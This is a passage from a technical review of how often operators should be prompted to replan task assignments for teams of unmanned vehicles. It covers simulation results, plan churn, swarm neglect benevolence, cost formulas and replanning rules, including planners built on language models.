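Southern collected far more data by replacing the human operator with a simulated one, to study what happens when communication between the vehicles and the ground station is poor. The simulated operator's timings came from the fixed-interval experiment, and it replanned as the consenters did. It spent an average of 5.2 seconds on each replan and tried to change the proposed plan 32% of the time. Southern ran 3,780 ten-minute missions with ten targets each, combining seven prompt intervals from 30 to 120 seconds with six message delays and three communication networks.

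The table gives the change in each average score, in percentage points, when the interval was longer. The averages cover all the delays and networks.

| Score | From 30 s to 75 s | From 75 s to 120 s | From 30 s to 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | +5.9, $p < 0.001$ | +0.5, $p = 0.993$ | +6.4, $p < 0.001$ |
| Targets found | +2.5, $p = 0.005$ | +1.9, $p = 0.088$ | +4.4, $p < 0.001$ |
| Time targets were tracked | −1.1, $p = 0.392$ | −2.0, $p = 0.002$ | −3.1, $p < 0.001$ |
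| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The spare-time explanation predicts this pattern. With longer intervals, the vehicles searched more and tracked known targets less. The gains were modest. In a mission with ten targets, 4.4 percentage points is less than half a target. It is an improvement of about 8% relative to the overall average of 54%, whereas the consenters outperformed the obedient operator by 20–50%. Where an operator sends the vehicles may therefore matter more than how often the planner prompts the operator.

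Southern suggests that the area covered stopped rising at intervals beyond 75 seconds because other events also trigger replans. An operator who has just created a search task or labelled a target hostile knows that the vehicles need a new plan, and doesn't have to wait for a prompt. This would also explain why the number of hostile targets destroyed barely depended on the interval.

Southern built one disadvantage of the 30-second interval into the simulation. Chat messages sometimes revealed that targets labelled unknown were friendly or hostile. People had acted on these messages less reliably when prompted every 30 seconds, so Southern had the simulated operator act on them correctly 40% of the time at that interval and 70% at every other interval. If an operator fails to relabel a friendly target, the vehicles keep tracking it and have less time to search. Some of the improvement in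 searching between 30 and 75 seconds may therefore reflect this assumption. The assumption can't explain why tracking got worse between 75 and 120 seconds, because the simulated operator was equally reliable at both.

The tracking result conflicts with that of Maere and colleagues, who found that more replanning went with worse tracking. Their operators, however, may have replanned more because they had lost targets. That could not happen in the simulation, where Southern set the replanning intervals. Southern checked the simulated missions against the human ones for area covered, targets found and hostile targets destroyed, and found no significant differences, but did not check tracking.

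The message delays are another way to look at late tasks. Each message took between 0 and 10 seconds to pass over a link. In the best-connected network, every vehicle could message every other vehicle and the ground station directly. In the worst-connected network, messages travelled one way around a ring, so with a 10-second delay on each link, a new task list took 40 seconds to reach the last vehicle.

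Slower messages delay tasks, but the area covered was 4.3 percentage points lower with a 10-second delay than with none ($p < 0.001$), so late tasks alone are not enough to improve searching. Southern attributes the drop to nearby vehicles searching some of the same ground because they could no longer coordinate their paths quickly. A longer prompt interval also delays tasks from the ground station, but vehicles can still share their positions and paths every second, so it can free up time for searching without this loss of coordination.

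Slow messages did much more damage to strikes. A 10-second delay reduced the share of hostile targets destroyed by about 17 percentage points, while the averages for the seven prompt intervals differed by less than 3 points. The difference is surprising because lengthening the interval from 30 to 120 seconds would add 45 seconds to the average wait for approval if operators replanned only when prompted. But an operator can avoid that wait by replanning early. Slow messages are harder to avoid because they can delay the report of a new target, the approved task list and the messages vehicles exchange to divide up tasks. If the vehicles lose the target in the meantime, the software cancels the strike task until they find it again.

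Southern also tested whether more frequent replanning could make up for poor communication, and found no evidence that it could. The effect of the prompt interval did not depend significantly on the message delay ($p = 0.404$) or the network ($p = 0.564$). But the simulated operator behaved the same way regardless of the delay, whereas a person who noticed the vehicles responding late might replan sooner or give instructions further in advance.

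## Plan instability as an explanation

Frequent replanning could also waste the vehicles' time, since a vehicle that turns back halfway to a target has usually gained nothing from the trip. This can happen even when the operator isn't busy or distracted, so it could help explain why the obedient operator's team covered less ground when replanning intervals were short.

### Measuring churn

A simple measure is the share of vehicles that a replan redirects away from an unfinished task:

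$$C = \frac{\text{vehicles whose next task changes before they finish it}}{\text{all vehicles}}$$

If a replan sends one of four vehicles somewhere else, $C$ is 25%. A vehicle that moves on to its next task after completing one doesn't count toward $C$.

To compare prompt intervals, researchers would also need the number of redirections per mission. Suppose $C$ averages 10% with a replan every 30 seconds and 20% with one every 120 seconds, because more changes between replans at the longer interval. In a ten-minute mission with four vehicles, the short interval produces 20 replans and eight redirections, while the long interval produces five replans and four redirections. The short interval therefore causes more churn, even though each replan is less disruptive.

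Some redirections are useful, such as handing a truck over to an aircraft it is now driving toward. Others respond to noise (random errors in the planner's estimates). The targets haven't changed, but the latest sensor reading makes one look slightly more valuable.

In a simulator, researchers can tell useful redirections from noise because they know the targets' true positions and values. They could use this information to score each redirection, and count it as useful only if the vehicle gains more than it loses by abandoning its current trip. A cruder sign of noise is a vehicle returning to a task it recently left when nothing new has happened since.

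### A UAV between two targets

Suppose a UAV flying at 100 metres a second starts 10 km from each of two targets, which lie in opposite directions. The targets are equally valuable, but small estimation errors reverse their ranking at every replan.

With a replan every 30 seconds, the UAV flies 3 km toward the first target and then turns back. By the next replan it is back at its starting point, and the planner sends it toward the first target again. After ten minutes it has flown 60 km over the same 3 km of ground without reaching either target. With a replan every 120 seconds, it reaches the first target after 100 seconds. Only the second target is then left, so the planner has no ranking to reverse, and the UAV reaches it 200 seconds later.

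A reversal at every replan is the worst case. If the ranking is instead a coin toss each time, the UAV will eventually get several results in a row that favor the same target. The table gives the average time to reach either target.

| Replan interval | If the ranking always reverses | If the ranking is random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Never arrives | 1,000 s |
| 30 s | Never arrives | 460 s |
| 45 s | Never arrives | 370 s |
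| 120 s | 100 s | 100 s |

Whether replanning does harm depends on how the replan interval compares with the travel time. If the targets were only 2 km away, the UAV would reach one in 20 seconds, so replanning every 30 seconds would do no harm.

The example also assumes that the planner gives little weight to distance. Many planners value a task less the longer a vehicle takes to reach it. A common formula for the total score of a vehicle's route is:

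$$S = \sum_j \lambda^{\tau_j} c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the value of target $j$, $\tau_j$ is the time the vehicle needs to reach it, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly value fades with time.

After 30 seconds, the UAV is 70 seconds from the first target and 130 seconds from the second. If $\lambda$ is 0.999 per second, the nearer target scores about 6% more than the other, so a modest error can still turn the UAV around. If $\lambda$ is 0.99, the nearer target scores 83% more, and only a very large error would turn the UAV around. A planner that strongly favors nearby tasks therefore becomes less likely to redirect a vehicle as it approaches its target, even if nobody designed the planner to prevent churn.

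### Churn in simulated UAV teams

Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, showed that CBBA, the auction algorithm used in OPS-USERS, can repeatedly change a vehicle's assignment. They simulated two UAVs and three targets and added random errors to the targets' values to represent sensor uncertainty about what each target was. One UAV kept switching among all three targets until near the end of its mission, when it settled on the wrong one.

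In a second example, CBBA first assigned all three targets to one UAV. At the second and third time steps that UAV had only target 3, and by the fourth it had targets 1 and 2 instead. Toward the end it had only target 2, and the other UAV had targets 1 and 3. Each new auction starts from different estimates, so the aircraft can end up flying back and forth even when every assignment is free of conflicts.

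To remedy this, they added a bonus to a target's score for any UAV that already had that target in its plan. In the first example, the UAV then settled on the correct target. In the second, the assignments settled on the best division of the targets by the fourth time step. With the bonus, the auction was still guaranteed to reach an agreement.

In a made-up example of such a bonus, two targets are each worth 10 points, and the planner's estimate of each value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner makes fresh estimates at every replan, the UAV will switch targets at half of the replans. A bonus of 2 points for keeping the current target cuts this to about 8%. But the bonus also delays useful switches. If the other target's true value rises to 12, the UAV has only a 50% chance of switching at the next replan, compared with 92% without the bonus.

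The bonus is adapted from an earlier method, filter-embedded task assignment, which instead subtracts points for changing the plan. It adjusts the penalty during the mission according to how much the plan has been changing, to suppress rapid back-and-forth switching while allowing slower changes. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006), in *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, combined this filter with robust planning, which chooses plans that should still work reasonably well if the estimates are wrong. In their simulations, the combination improved the worst outcomes while limiting plan changes.

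These results show that noise can make a planner unstable and that filtering can steady it, but not how often noise causes instability in a realistic mission. Bertuccelli and colleagues chose an example with two UAVs and three targets because it was small enough to show clearly, and they call their work on churn preliminary.

Their larger simulation had much less churn. Three simulated Predator aircraft chased cars whose movements came from GPS recordings of 40 cars driving around Lubbock, Texas. The planner updated the aircraft's routes every ten seconds. In that time, an aircraft flew 360 metres and a car at average speed travelled about 156. Although the cars kept changing direction, the aircraft's immediate plans did not churn significantly.

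This suggests that frequent replanning with moving targets isn't enough to cause serious churn. But the planner had the cars' exact positions and gave every car the same value, so its inputs contained no noise that could change the plan. It also scored nearby cars higher. A planner with uncertain information about a few distant targets could behave very differently.

### Neglect benevolence in robot swarms

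Research on robot swarms offers another reason to leave vehicles alone for a while. Each robot in a swarm follows simple rules based on what its neighbors are doing, and a new command can take time to spread through the group. Some swarms do better if the operator lets them settle before giving the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence. Fan-out estimates instead assume that performance declines with neglect.

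In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so it was important to keep the swarm together.

The operator could tell the whole swarm which way to go, but each robot's estimate of that direction had a random error. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbors' headings. Over several rounds, the robots that were still in contact converged on a common heading. A new command brought back the random errors, and the robots had to converge again. The operator could also tell the robots to move closer to distant neighbors and away from very near ones, which kept the group together but could interfere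 with this convergence.

Each person ran three missions: one without delays, one in which messages took ten seconds to travel each way, and one with the same delays and a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands per mission | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
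| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots were linked to one another and is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups. With delays, operators gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm was better connected ($p < 0.001$). Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because waiting to see the effect of one command gave the swarm time to settle before the next.

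But the better-connected swarms did not find more targets. Operators found significantly fewer targets with a delay and no predictive display than they did without a delay ($p = 0.021$). With a delay and the display, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.467$). The delay also made the swarm harder to steer, which could have hidden a benefit from giving fewer commands. A clearer test would keep messages instant and require some operators to wait between commands.

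Comparing the operators' strategies was also inconclusive. Some operators followed most of their direction commands with a command to keep together, while others used that command much less. Those who used it least covered less ground ($p = 0.040$), but their swarms were more likely to agree on a direction. Both groups found similar numbers of targets.

*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) summarizes such experiments as showing that delaying a command could improve performance. That overstates these results, which show that frequent commands can leave a swarm less connected, but not that they reduce the number of targets it finds.

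### Why waiting can be faster

The theoretical case is stronger. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it exists in a class of linear systems, and developed an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command. Sycara says the proof covers all stable linear time-invariant systems, those that settle on their own and follow linear rules that don't change over time.

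Neglect benevolence can occur even with a single robot moving along a line. Suppose a robot starts at 0 metres, heads for a point at 10 metres, and covers 10% of the remaining distance each second. Just as it sets off, the operator decides it should go to 6 metres instead. If the operator changes the destination immediately, the robot takes 39 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it, because the robot slows down as it approaches. If the operator waits nine seconds, the robot is already at about 6.1 metres, because it moves faster toward a more distant destination. The operator then changes the destination, and the robot is within 10 centimetres of it three seconds later, for a total of 12 seconds.

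An operator can sometimes save time by letting the old command carry the system close to the new goal. In one of Sycara's examples, in which a swarm changes formation, the best time to give the new command was at 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another, the swarm split when the operator gave the command immediately, and only four robots reached the goal, but all the robots reached it when the operator waited.

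*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that participants learned to approximate the best time to give a swarm input, and that displays could help by making the swarm's progress toward agreement easier to see. However, *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues) notes that people in that research almost always acted too early.

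### Does this apply to task auctions?

The swarm results don't carry over directly to OPS-USERS because its vehicles can agree on a plan in less than a second. Bertuccelli and colleagues found that even with eight aircraft and 50 targets, their system could plan and display the routes in under three seconds. If the operator accepts a new task list every 30 seconds, the vehicles will normally have agreed on how to divide the previous tasks long before the next list is accepted.

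If short intervals hurt performance because the vehicles haven't finished dividing the last list, they should hurt most when messages are slow, since slow messages could prolong the auction. In Southern's simulations, the effect of the prompt interval did not depend significantly on the message delay. This is evidence against unfinished auctions as the explanation, although the delay may have been too short to matter at most of the intervals.

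Flying to a task takes much longer than agreeing on which vehicle should do it, so an operator might have reason to let vehicles finish their trips. This is the same problem as in the example of the UAV between two targets, and explaining it doesn't require the theory of swarm motion.

Human interference can also harm a swarm that chooses among options instead of keeping a formation. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that select a site the way honeybees choose a nest. When a simulated operator tried to draw them to a good site surrounded by traps, the swarm lost no more than 21% of its robots if the operator's influence was weak, but at least 80% if it was strong. However, the study varied the operator's influence, not the time between commands, so its results support limiting bad instructions more than limiting frequent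 ones.

### Churn in OPS-USERS

In OPS-USERS, the vehicles can swap approved tasks on their own, so reassignments also happen without a replan by the operator. Noisy estimates could therefore make vehicles turn back and forth just as easily when the operator replans every 120 seconds as when the operator replans every 30. Churn could explain the difference between the intervals only if it came mainly from changes to the approved task list.

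The type of noise that Bertuccelli and colleagues simulated is also less likely in OPS-USERS. In their simulation, the targets' values changed randomly with each sensor reading, whereas a target in OPS-USERS keeps its priority until the operator changes it. Uncertainty about the targets' positions could still add noise.

A new task list could still cause a lot of reassignment. A vehicle that loses one task in the auction also gives up the tasks it added afterward, so adding one high-priority target can change the plans of several vehicles. But the new target is a good reason to change them, so much of this reassignment may be useful.

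Churn can explain the smaller area covered at short intervals, because a vehicle that keeps retracing its route covers little new ground. The spare-time explanation also fits this result, but tracking performance can help distinguish the two. Tracking should be worse at short intervals if vehicles often abandon their trips, and better if longer intervals merely delay tracking tasks.

Southern's simulations favor the spare-time explanation, because tracking was better with prompts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds. Some churn may still have occurred, but it didn't outweigh the benefit of sending out tracking tasks sooner.

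In the experiment with an adjustable prompt interval, however, tracking was worst when the interval started at 30 seconds. Maere and colleagues also found that more replanning went with worse tracking. Both results fit churn, but neither is strong evidence for it. Operators replanned at similar rates whichever interval they started with, so they probably didn't send out many more task lists after the 30-second start. Lost targets may also have led to the extra replanning, rather than the reverse.

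The consenters' results also weaken the churn explanation. Their changes to the plans and their search tasks should have redirected the vehicles more often than the obedient operator did, yet they covered more ground at the 30- and 45-second intervals. Redirecting vehicles evidently did more good than harm when the operator had a better place to send them, so a high value of $C$ wouldn't by itself show that replanning was wasteful.

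Results from the busier OPS-USERS missions are consistent with churn but are a weak test of it. The faster vehicles in these missions should have finished more trips between replans, which could explain why the prompt interval made no significant difference to performance. But the operators' actual replan intervals were so similar that little difference would be expected with or without churn.

A measured reassignment rate would be far more informative than these indirect comparisons, but Cummings and colleagues don't give one in their account of the fixed-interval experiment. *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, the MIT thesis by their co-author Andrew Whitten, is a promising place to look for one, though a rate from missions with different prompts or tasks would not show what happened in this experiment. Without a rate for each prompt interval,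 churn remains a hypothesis for the OPS-USERS results.

If records of the vehicles' assignments survive, researchers could calculate $C$ directly and check how often vehicles returned to tasks they had abandoned. They could also run the simulator without an operator and resend the vehicles the same task list every 30 seconds in some missions and every 120 seconds in others. If the vehicles still covered less ground at the shorter interval, with no new tasks and no operator to be distracted, the likely cause would be the repeated division of the same work.

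## Rules for deciding when to replan

Vehicles waste effort when they keep changing course or follow an outdated plan. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the second problem with simulations in which a UAV had to meet a ground vehicle before running low on energy, despite wind gusts, GPS errors and a cruising speed 15% lower than the plan assumed. The UAV cut into its energy safety margin 83% of the time without replanning and 20% of the time with it.

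A rule for when to replan has to balance the drawbacks of each replan against the drawbacks of keeping a plan after events have made a better one available.

### A formula for the best interval

Suppose each replan costs $c$ points in lost attention and wasted flying. Between replans, the plan gradually goes out of date, so that $t$ seconds after a replan the team is losing $ht$ points per second. If the operator replans every $T$ seconds, these losses add up to $hT^2/2$ between one replan and the next. Dividing both costs by $T$ gives the average cost per second:

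$$J(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{hT}{2}$$

We can interpret $h$ as the rate at which new tasks appear, multiplied by the points a task loses for each second it waits. If a new task appears every 50 seconds on average and each task loses 0.2 points per second of waiting, $h$ is 0.004.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, $-c/T^2 + h/2$, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

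$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h}}$$

With $c = 10$ and $h = 0.004$, the best interval is about 71 seconds. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for OPS-USERS.

| Interval | Cost of replanning | Cost of rigidity | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 45 s | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 71 s | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 120 s | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

In this example, performance does not plateau, and the best interval lies between 45 and 120 seconds. The totals at those two intervals differ by only about 4%. An experiment with a few dozen people would probably miss that difference, and performance would seem to level off after 45 seconds, as it did for the consenters.

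The cost curve is shallow near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of $c$ and $h$ are enough. When in doubt, an interval that is too long is safer than one that is too short. In the example, replanning 41 seconds too soon raises the cost 39% above the minimum, compared with 14% for replanning 49 seconds too late.

The formula assumes that tasks appear steadily, but a vehicle may find three targets in ten seconds and then nothing for several minutes. It treats all replans as equally useful, although one that sends out a strike task may be worth far more than one that slightly rearranges a search. It also treats $c$ as constant, but an interruption does more harm when the operator is approving a missile launch than when little is happening. Other rules are designed to trigger replans when they are most useful instead of at even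 intervals.

### Fixed intervals

The simplest rule is to prompt the operator every $T$ seconds. Operators know when to expect the next prompt, and if they follow the timetable, no task waits longer than $T$. The software doesn't need to recognize what has changed, so the rule also works for gradual problems, such as a UAV burning slightly more fuel than expected.

Replanning on a timetable ignores events, so an urgent task may have to wait for most of an interval. Operators who can set the interval, as with the dial in OPS-USERS, can choose one that suits them, but it will not account for sudden events unless they keep adjusting it.

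Research on game-playing language models suggests that no single interval suits every task. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model write a plan every step, every two steps, every four and so on, in a graph-searching task and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Across 100 runs of each, an intermediate "Goldilocks" frequency worked better than planning at every step or never planning.

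*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite in BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a grid world. Its agent did best when it replanned at every step, and its success rate was 14.96% lower when it replanned every five steps. But this agent normally replanned at every step, so the longer intervals may have put it at a disadvantage. Games like Crafter also pause while the model plans, whereas the targets in OPS-USERS keep moving.

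### Replanning on events

An event-driven planner replans when something specific happens. Calvo, Silano and Capitán (2022), in *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots*, describe one for UAVs that inspect power lines and help repair crews. It reconsiders the assignments when:

- a UAV finishes a task;
- a new task arrives or someone changes an existing one;
- a UAV loses or regains its connection;
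- a battery fault leaves a UAV unable to finish its plan.

Progress can also trigger replanning. The planner in *HULK* (2026), which coordinates large robot teams, replans when a team has completed more than half of its assigned tasks, when new missions arrive, or when part of a plan becomes impossible.

To see how an event rule differs from a timetable, suppose the operator labels a boat hostile 62 seconds into a mission, labels a truck at 66 seconds and creates a search task at 70. Nothing else happens until the operator labels another boat at 150 seconds. For simplicity, assume accepting a plan takes no time.

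| Rule | Times of replans | Average wait per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 s | 60, 120 and 180 s | 48 s |
| Immediately after each event | 62, 66, 70 and 150 s | 0 s |
| 10 s after the first new event | 72 and 160 s | 7 s |

The timetable's poor result here is partly bad luck, because three tasks appear just after a replan. If the timetable had started 12 seconds later, the average wait would have been 15 seconds. Over all possible starting times, the average wait is 30 seconds.

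Waiting ten seconds before replanning lets the operator finish all three jobs and then approve them together. If the system replanned immediately, its first prompt would interrupt the operator just before they labelled the truck, and its second just before they created the search task. Immediate replanning looks ideal in the example only because the example ignores the operator's time.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, measured the effects of this kind of batching in simulated missions without human operators. Four robots had to visit 50 places, 42 of which they learned about during the mission. The robots received new tasks one at a time, in batches of two, four or eight, or in batches of up to four with a ten-second limit on the wait. When a new batch arrived, the robots continued to the places they were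 already heading for.

Batching delayed tasks when new ones appeared infrequently. If a task appears every 13 seconds on average, the first in a batch of four waits about 40 seconds for the other three, and the average wait across the batch is about 20 seconds. In the simulations, batches of four increased the average time from a task's appearance to its completion by 20 to 24 seconds, depending on the algorithm. For one algorithm, the average rose from 14 to 34 seconds, but with the ten-second limit it rose to only 21 seconds.

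Batching reduced the processors' work in 31 of 48 comparisons, but sometimes increased it. It was most worthwhile when tasks arrived in quick succession. When a new task arrived every 1.7 seconds on average, the ten-second limit cut one algorithm's work by 19% and added only 1.4 seconds to the average completion time.

In four missions with that same algorithm, batches of four shortened the average completion time by 39% on a much slower processor but lengthened it by 28% on the fast one. The robots could not move while their processors worked out assignments, so fewer interruptions saved more time on the slow processor. A person who needs several seconds to compare schedules may be more like the slow processor, which is a reason to try a short delay before each prompt in OPS-USERS.

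Event rules can miss changes that build up gradually. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, address this by adding a time limit. In their version of CBBA, robots negotiate after events such as a failed action or the discovery of a high-priority target, and also if too much time has passed. The time limit gets shorter when there is more conflict over tasks. In simulations, the robots completed about as many tasks as they did under strategies that relied on heavy communication, often with about a tenth of the network traffic. However, fewer messages between robots may not reduce the number of plans an operator would have to check.

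An event rule also depends on the vehicles receiving the message. *CC-OPI* (2026) points out that an order for a whole swarm to pause and replan can't reach UAVs that have lost contact. Its planner instead lets the UAVs that learn of a new task respond locally. A fault that soon goes away can also trigger unnecessary replanning, so Calvo and colleagues use a timer to ignore brief losses of connection.

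### A minimum predicted improvement

OPS-USERS normally prompts the operator only if a new plan beats the current one by a set percentage, 5% or 10% depending on the version. If $S$ is the planner's score for a plan and $\theta$ is the threshold, the rule is to prompt when:

$$\frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{current}}}{S_{\text{current}}} > \theta$$

Prompting the operator only when a new plan outscores the current one by a set threshold filters out trivial changes without requiring a list of important events. Small gains can still add up to a prompt, because the planner keeps comparing new plans with the same current one, and the gap may grow until it passes the threshold. But a task that adds little to the total score, such as checking on one low-priority target, may never trigger a prompt by itself.

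Ideally, the planner would prompt the operator whenever the expected gain from a replan exceeded the loss it caused. Paglieri and colleagues propose the same principle for language models, counting computing time, delay and unstable behavior as losses. A percentage threshold only approximates this rule. A 5% gain is 50 points if the current plan scores 1,000, but only five if it scores 100, as it might near the end of a mission. If replanning loses ten points, the planner should prompt only in the first case.

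Errors in the scores can also trigger prompts. Suppose a new plan is no better than the current one, but the planner's estimate of the gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The estimate will exceed a 5% threshold about 4.8% of the time. If the planner checks every ten seconds and the errors are independent, the operator will get about three false prompts in a ten-minute mission. With a 10% threshold, the operator would get about one false prompt every 40 missions. The higher threshold would also suppress prompts for real gains between 5% and 10%, so the right choice depends on how accurate the planner's scores are.

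### A penalty for changing assignments

A threshold limits how often the operator sees a new plan, but a plan that passes the threshold can still redirect every vehicle. To discourage this, designers can make the planner penalize each reassignment. Bertuccelli and colleagues did something similar by giving a UAV a bonus for keeping its current target.

Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, add the penalty to the total cost that their planner tries to minimize:

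$$J_{\text{total}} = J + \lambda \sum_{i,m} \left| a_{i,m}^{\text{new}} - a_{i,m}^{\text{old}} \right|$$

$J$ is the ordinary cost of the plan, and $a_{i,m}$ is 1 if robot $i$ has task $m$ and 0 if it doesn't. Moving a robot from one task to another changes two of these values, which adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, so the planner will make the move only if it lowers $J$ by more than $2\lambda$.

Cline and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with three tasks. In one run, the progress readings from one robot became noisy, and the software declared a fault 1.1 seconds later. It took that robot off its task, gave the task to a healthy robot, and gave the healthy robot's old task to a spare. They describe the reassignment as limited, but they don't report how much reassignment occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty's benefit is unclear.

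Their software also waits for several abnormal readings in a row before it declares a fault. If 5% of a healthy robot's readings look abnormal and the errors are independent, the chance that a given set of three consecutive readings all look abnormal is about one in 8,000. Waiting for three readings delays the detection of a real fault by at least two readings.

If the penalty for reassigning vehicles is too large, they will stick to bad assignments. A uniform penalty also ignores how much work a change would waste, which is much less for a vehicle that has just set off than for one about to arrive. Calvo and colleagues' more selective planner penalizes interrupting a task already under way and takes account of the user's priorities.

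### Freezing near-term tasks

Factories have a similar problem with schedules that keep changing, which production planners call "schedule nervousness". Late changes are the most disruptive, because workers may already have fetched the materials and set up the machines. A common remedy is a frozen horizon, in which planners leave the next few days or weeks of the schedule alone and revise only what comes later.

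A UAV planner could freeze every task that a vehicle is due to start in the next minute, or just the task it is already flying to. Freezing the current task would stop the reversals in the example of the UAV between two targets, while a penalty would stop them only if it were larger than the errors in the planner's estimates.

Freezing the next part of a vehicle's plan is risky because it blocks changes however good the reason for them. If a hostile boat appears beside a UAV whose plan is frozen for the next minute, the boat may escape before the UAV can respond. Designers can make exceptions for urgent tasks, but the freeze will achieve little if operators mark most tasks as urgent.

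Replanning rules can also limit how often the whole plan changes. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller for robots and similar agents that sets a minimum time between replans, called a cooldown, and a minimum time for keeping each new plan. As a result, an event that would normally trigger replanning may not do so.

A short delay before the first prompt handles bursts better than a cooldown after it. In the example with the boat and the truck, a prompt at 62 seconds followed by a 45-second cooldown would keep the truck and the search task waiting until 107 seconds. A ten-second delay would send out all three tasks at 72 seconds.

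### Repairing part of the plan

A planner can also keep most of the old plan and change only what no longer works, which is called plan repair. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared repair with replanning from scratch. In its experiments, repair produced more stable plans, meaning that more of the old plan survived, and found them more efficiently.

In a simulation from *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025), one of four UAVs was destroyed 50 seconds into a mission with two tasks unfinished, and the planner inserted both into another UAV's existing sequence. That UAV completed seven tasks, while the other two survivors had originally been assigned four and five. Repairing a plan this way is quick in simple cases, but it can leave the work unevenly divided.

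*Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2018) presents a compromise between a quick repair and a complete rerun for auctions like the one in OPS-USERS. In a quick repair, the vehicles keep all their existing tasks when a new task appears and bid only on the new one. This is fast, but a vehicle with a full schedule can't take the new task even if it is the best vehicle for it. In a complete rerun, the vehicles give up all their tasks and hold the whole auction again, which is slow and may change the entire plan.

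With partial replanning, the vehicles give up only the tasks with the lowest bids and auction those again along with the new task. Giving up a high-bid task would undermine the later, lower bids that depended on it, and the vehicles might never agree.

The maximum number of communication rounds needed for a full auction is proportional to $n_t D$, where $n_t$ is the number of tasks and $D$ is the greatest number of links a message must cross between two vehicles. If the team has already agreed on its old tasks and gives up only the $n_{\text{reset}}$ lowest bids across the whole team, the maximum is proportional to $n_{\text{reset}} D$ instead. Giving up 24 of 80 tasks therefore reduces the maximum by about 70%.

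Buckman and colleagues tested partial replanning in 100 simulated scenarios with eight UAVs, 80 initial tasks and eight new tasks that arrived one at a time. It took fewer rounds on average than a full auction. It also scored better than keeping all the old assignments, and generally came closer to the full auction's score. When every UAV gave up the same number of tasks, the UAVs sometimes took as long to agree as in a full auction. Giving up the tasks with the lowest bids across the team was faster.

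Speed matters less in OPS-USERS, where planning is already almost instant. Repair might still save the operator time, because a proposal that changes two tasks should be easier to check than one that rearranges all ten. But a poor early decision can persist through repeated repairs, so a planner that relies on repair may still need an occasional full replan.

### Tests with human operators

Most of these rules have little or no evidence from human operators. Buckman and colleagues, Lott and Honary, Cline and colleagues, and Aznar and colleagues tested their algorithms without an operator who had to read and approve the plans. Their results show how a rule affects vehicles and computers, but not whether operators would find the prompts less disruptive or the plans easier to judge.

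The OPS-USERS experiments involved people, but tested only fixed intervals, intervals that operators could adjust, and prompts based on a minimum improvement. They didn't compare different improvement thresholds, or test a threshold against a timetable in the same missions. Such a comparison would need only small changes to the existing simulator. Researchers could also test whether operators spend less time on each replan when prompts are delayed by ten seconds, or when the planner keeps as much of the old plan as possible.

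### Planners built on language models

Some newer planners use a language model to turn a person's instructions into tasks for robots. Many of them replan in response to events. The planner in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) calls its language model again when a robot can't complete a task, when relevant objects appear or change on the map, or when all the robots have finished. *PEACE* (2026), a planner for UAVs, replans after a failure but limits how much replanning can follow.

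Language models may also make plans less stable. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) compared the plans that several methods produced over 20 runs. Methods that used language models alone were less consistent than those that combined a language model with formal logic or an optimizer. An operator could therefore get a very different proposal when nothing in the mission had changed, so switching penalties and plan repair become more valuable.

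*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared four rules for when a language-model agent working with a partner should interrupt its plan. The table shows how much the choice of rule mattered in one setting.

| When the agent replanned | Replans per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| When the partner completed a step or held a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |
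| When a separate language model advised it | 119 | 1,480 |
| When events contradicted the agent's beliefs about its partner | 2 | 1,533 |

The rewards differ by less than 4%, but the number of replans varies more than eightyfold. That number would matter a great deal if a person had to approve each plan. A similar rule for OPS-USERS might prompt the operator to replan when a target leaves the area where the plan assumed it would stay, but not every time a vehicle finishes a routine task.

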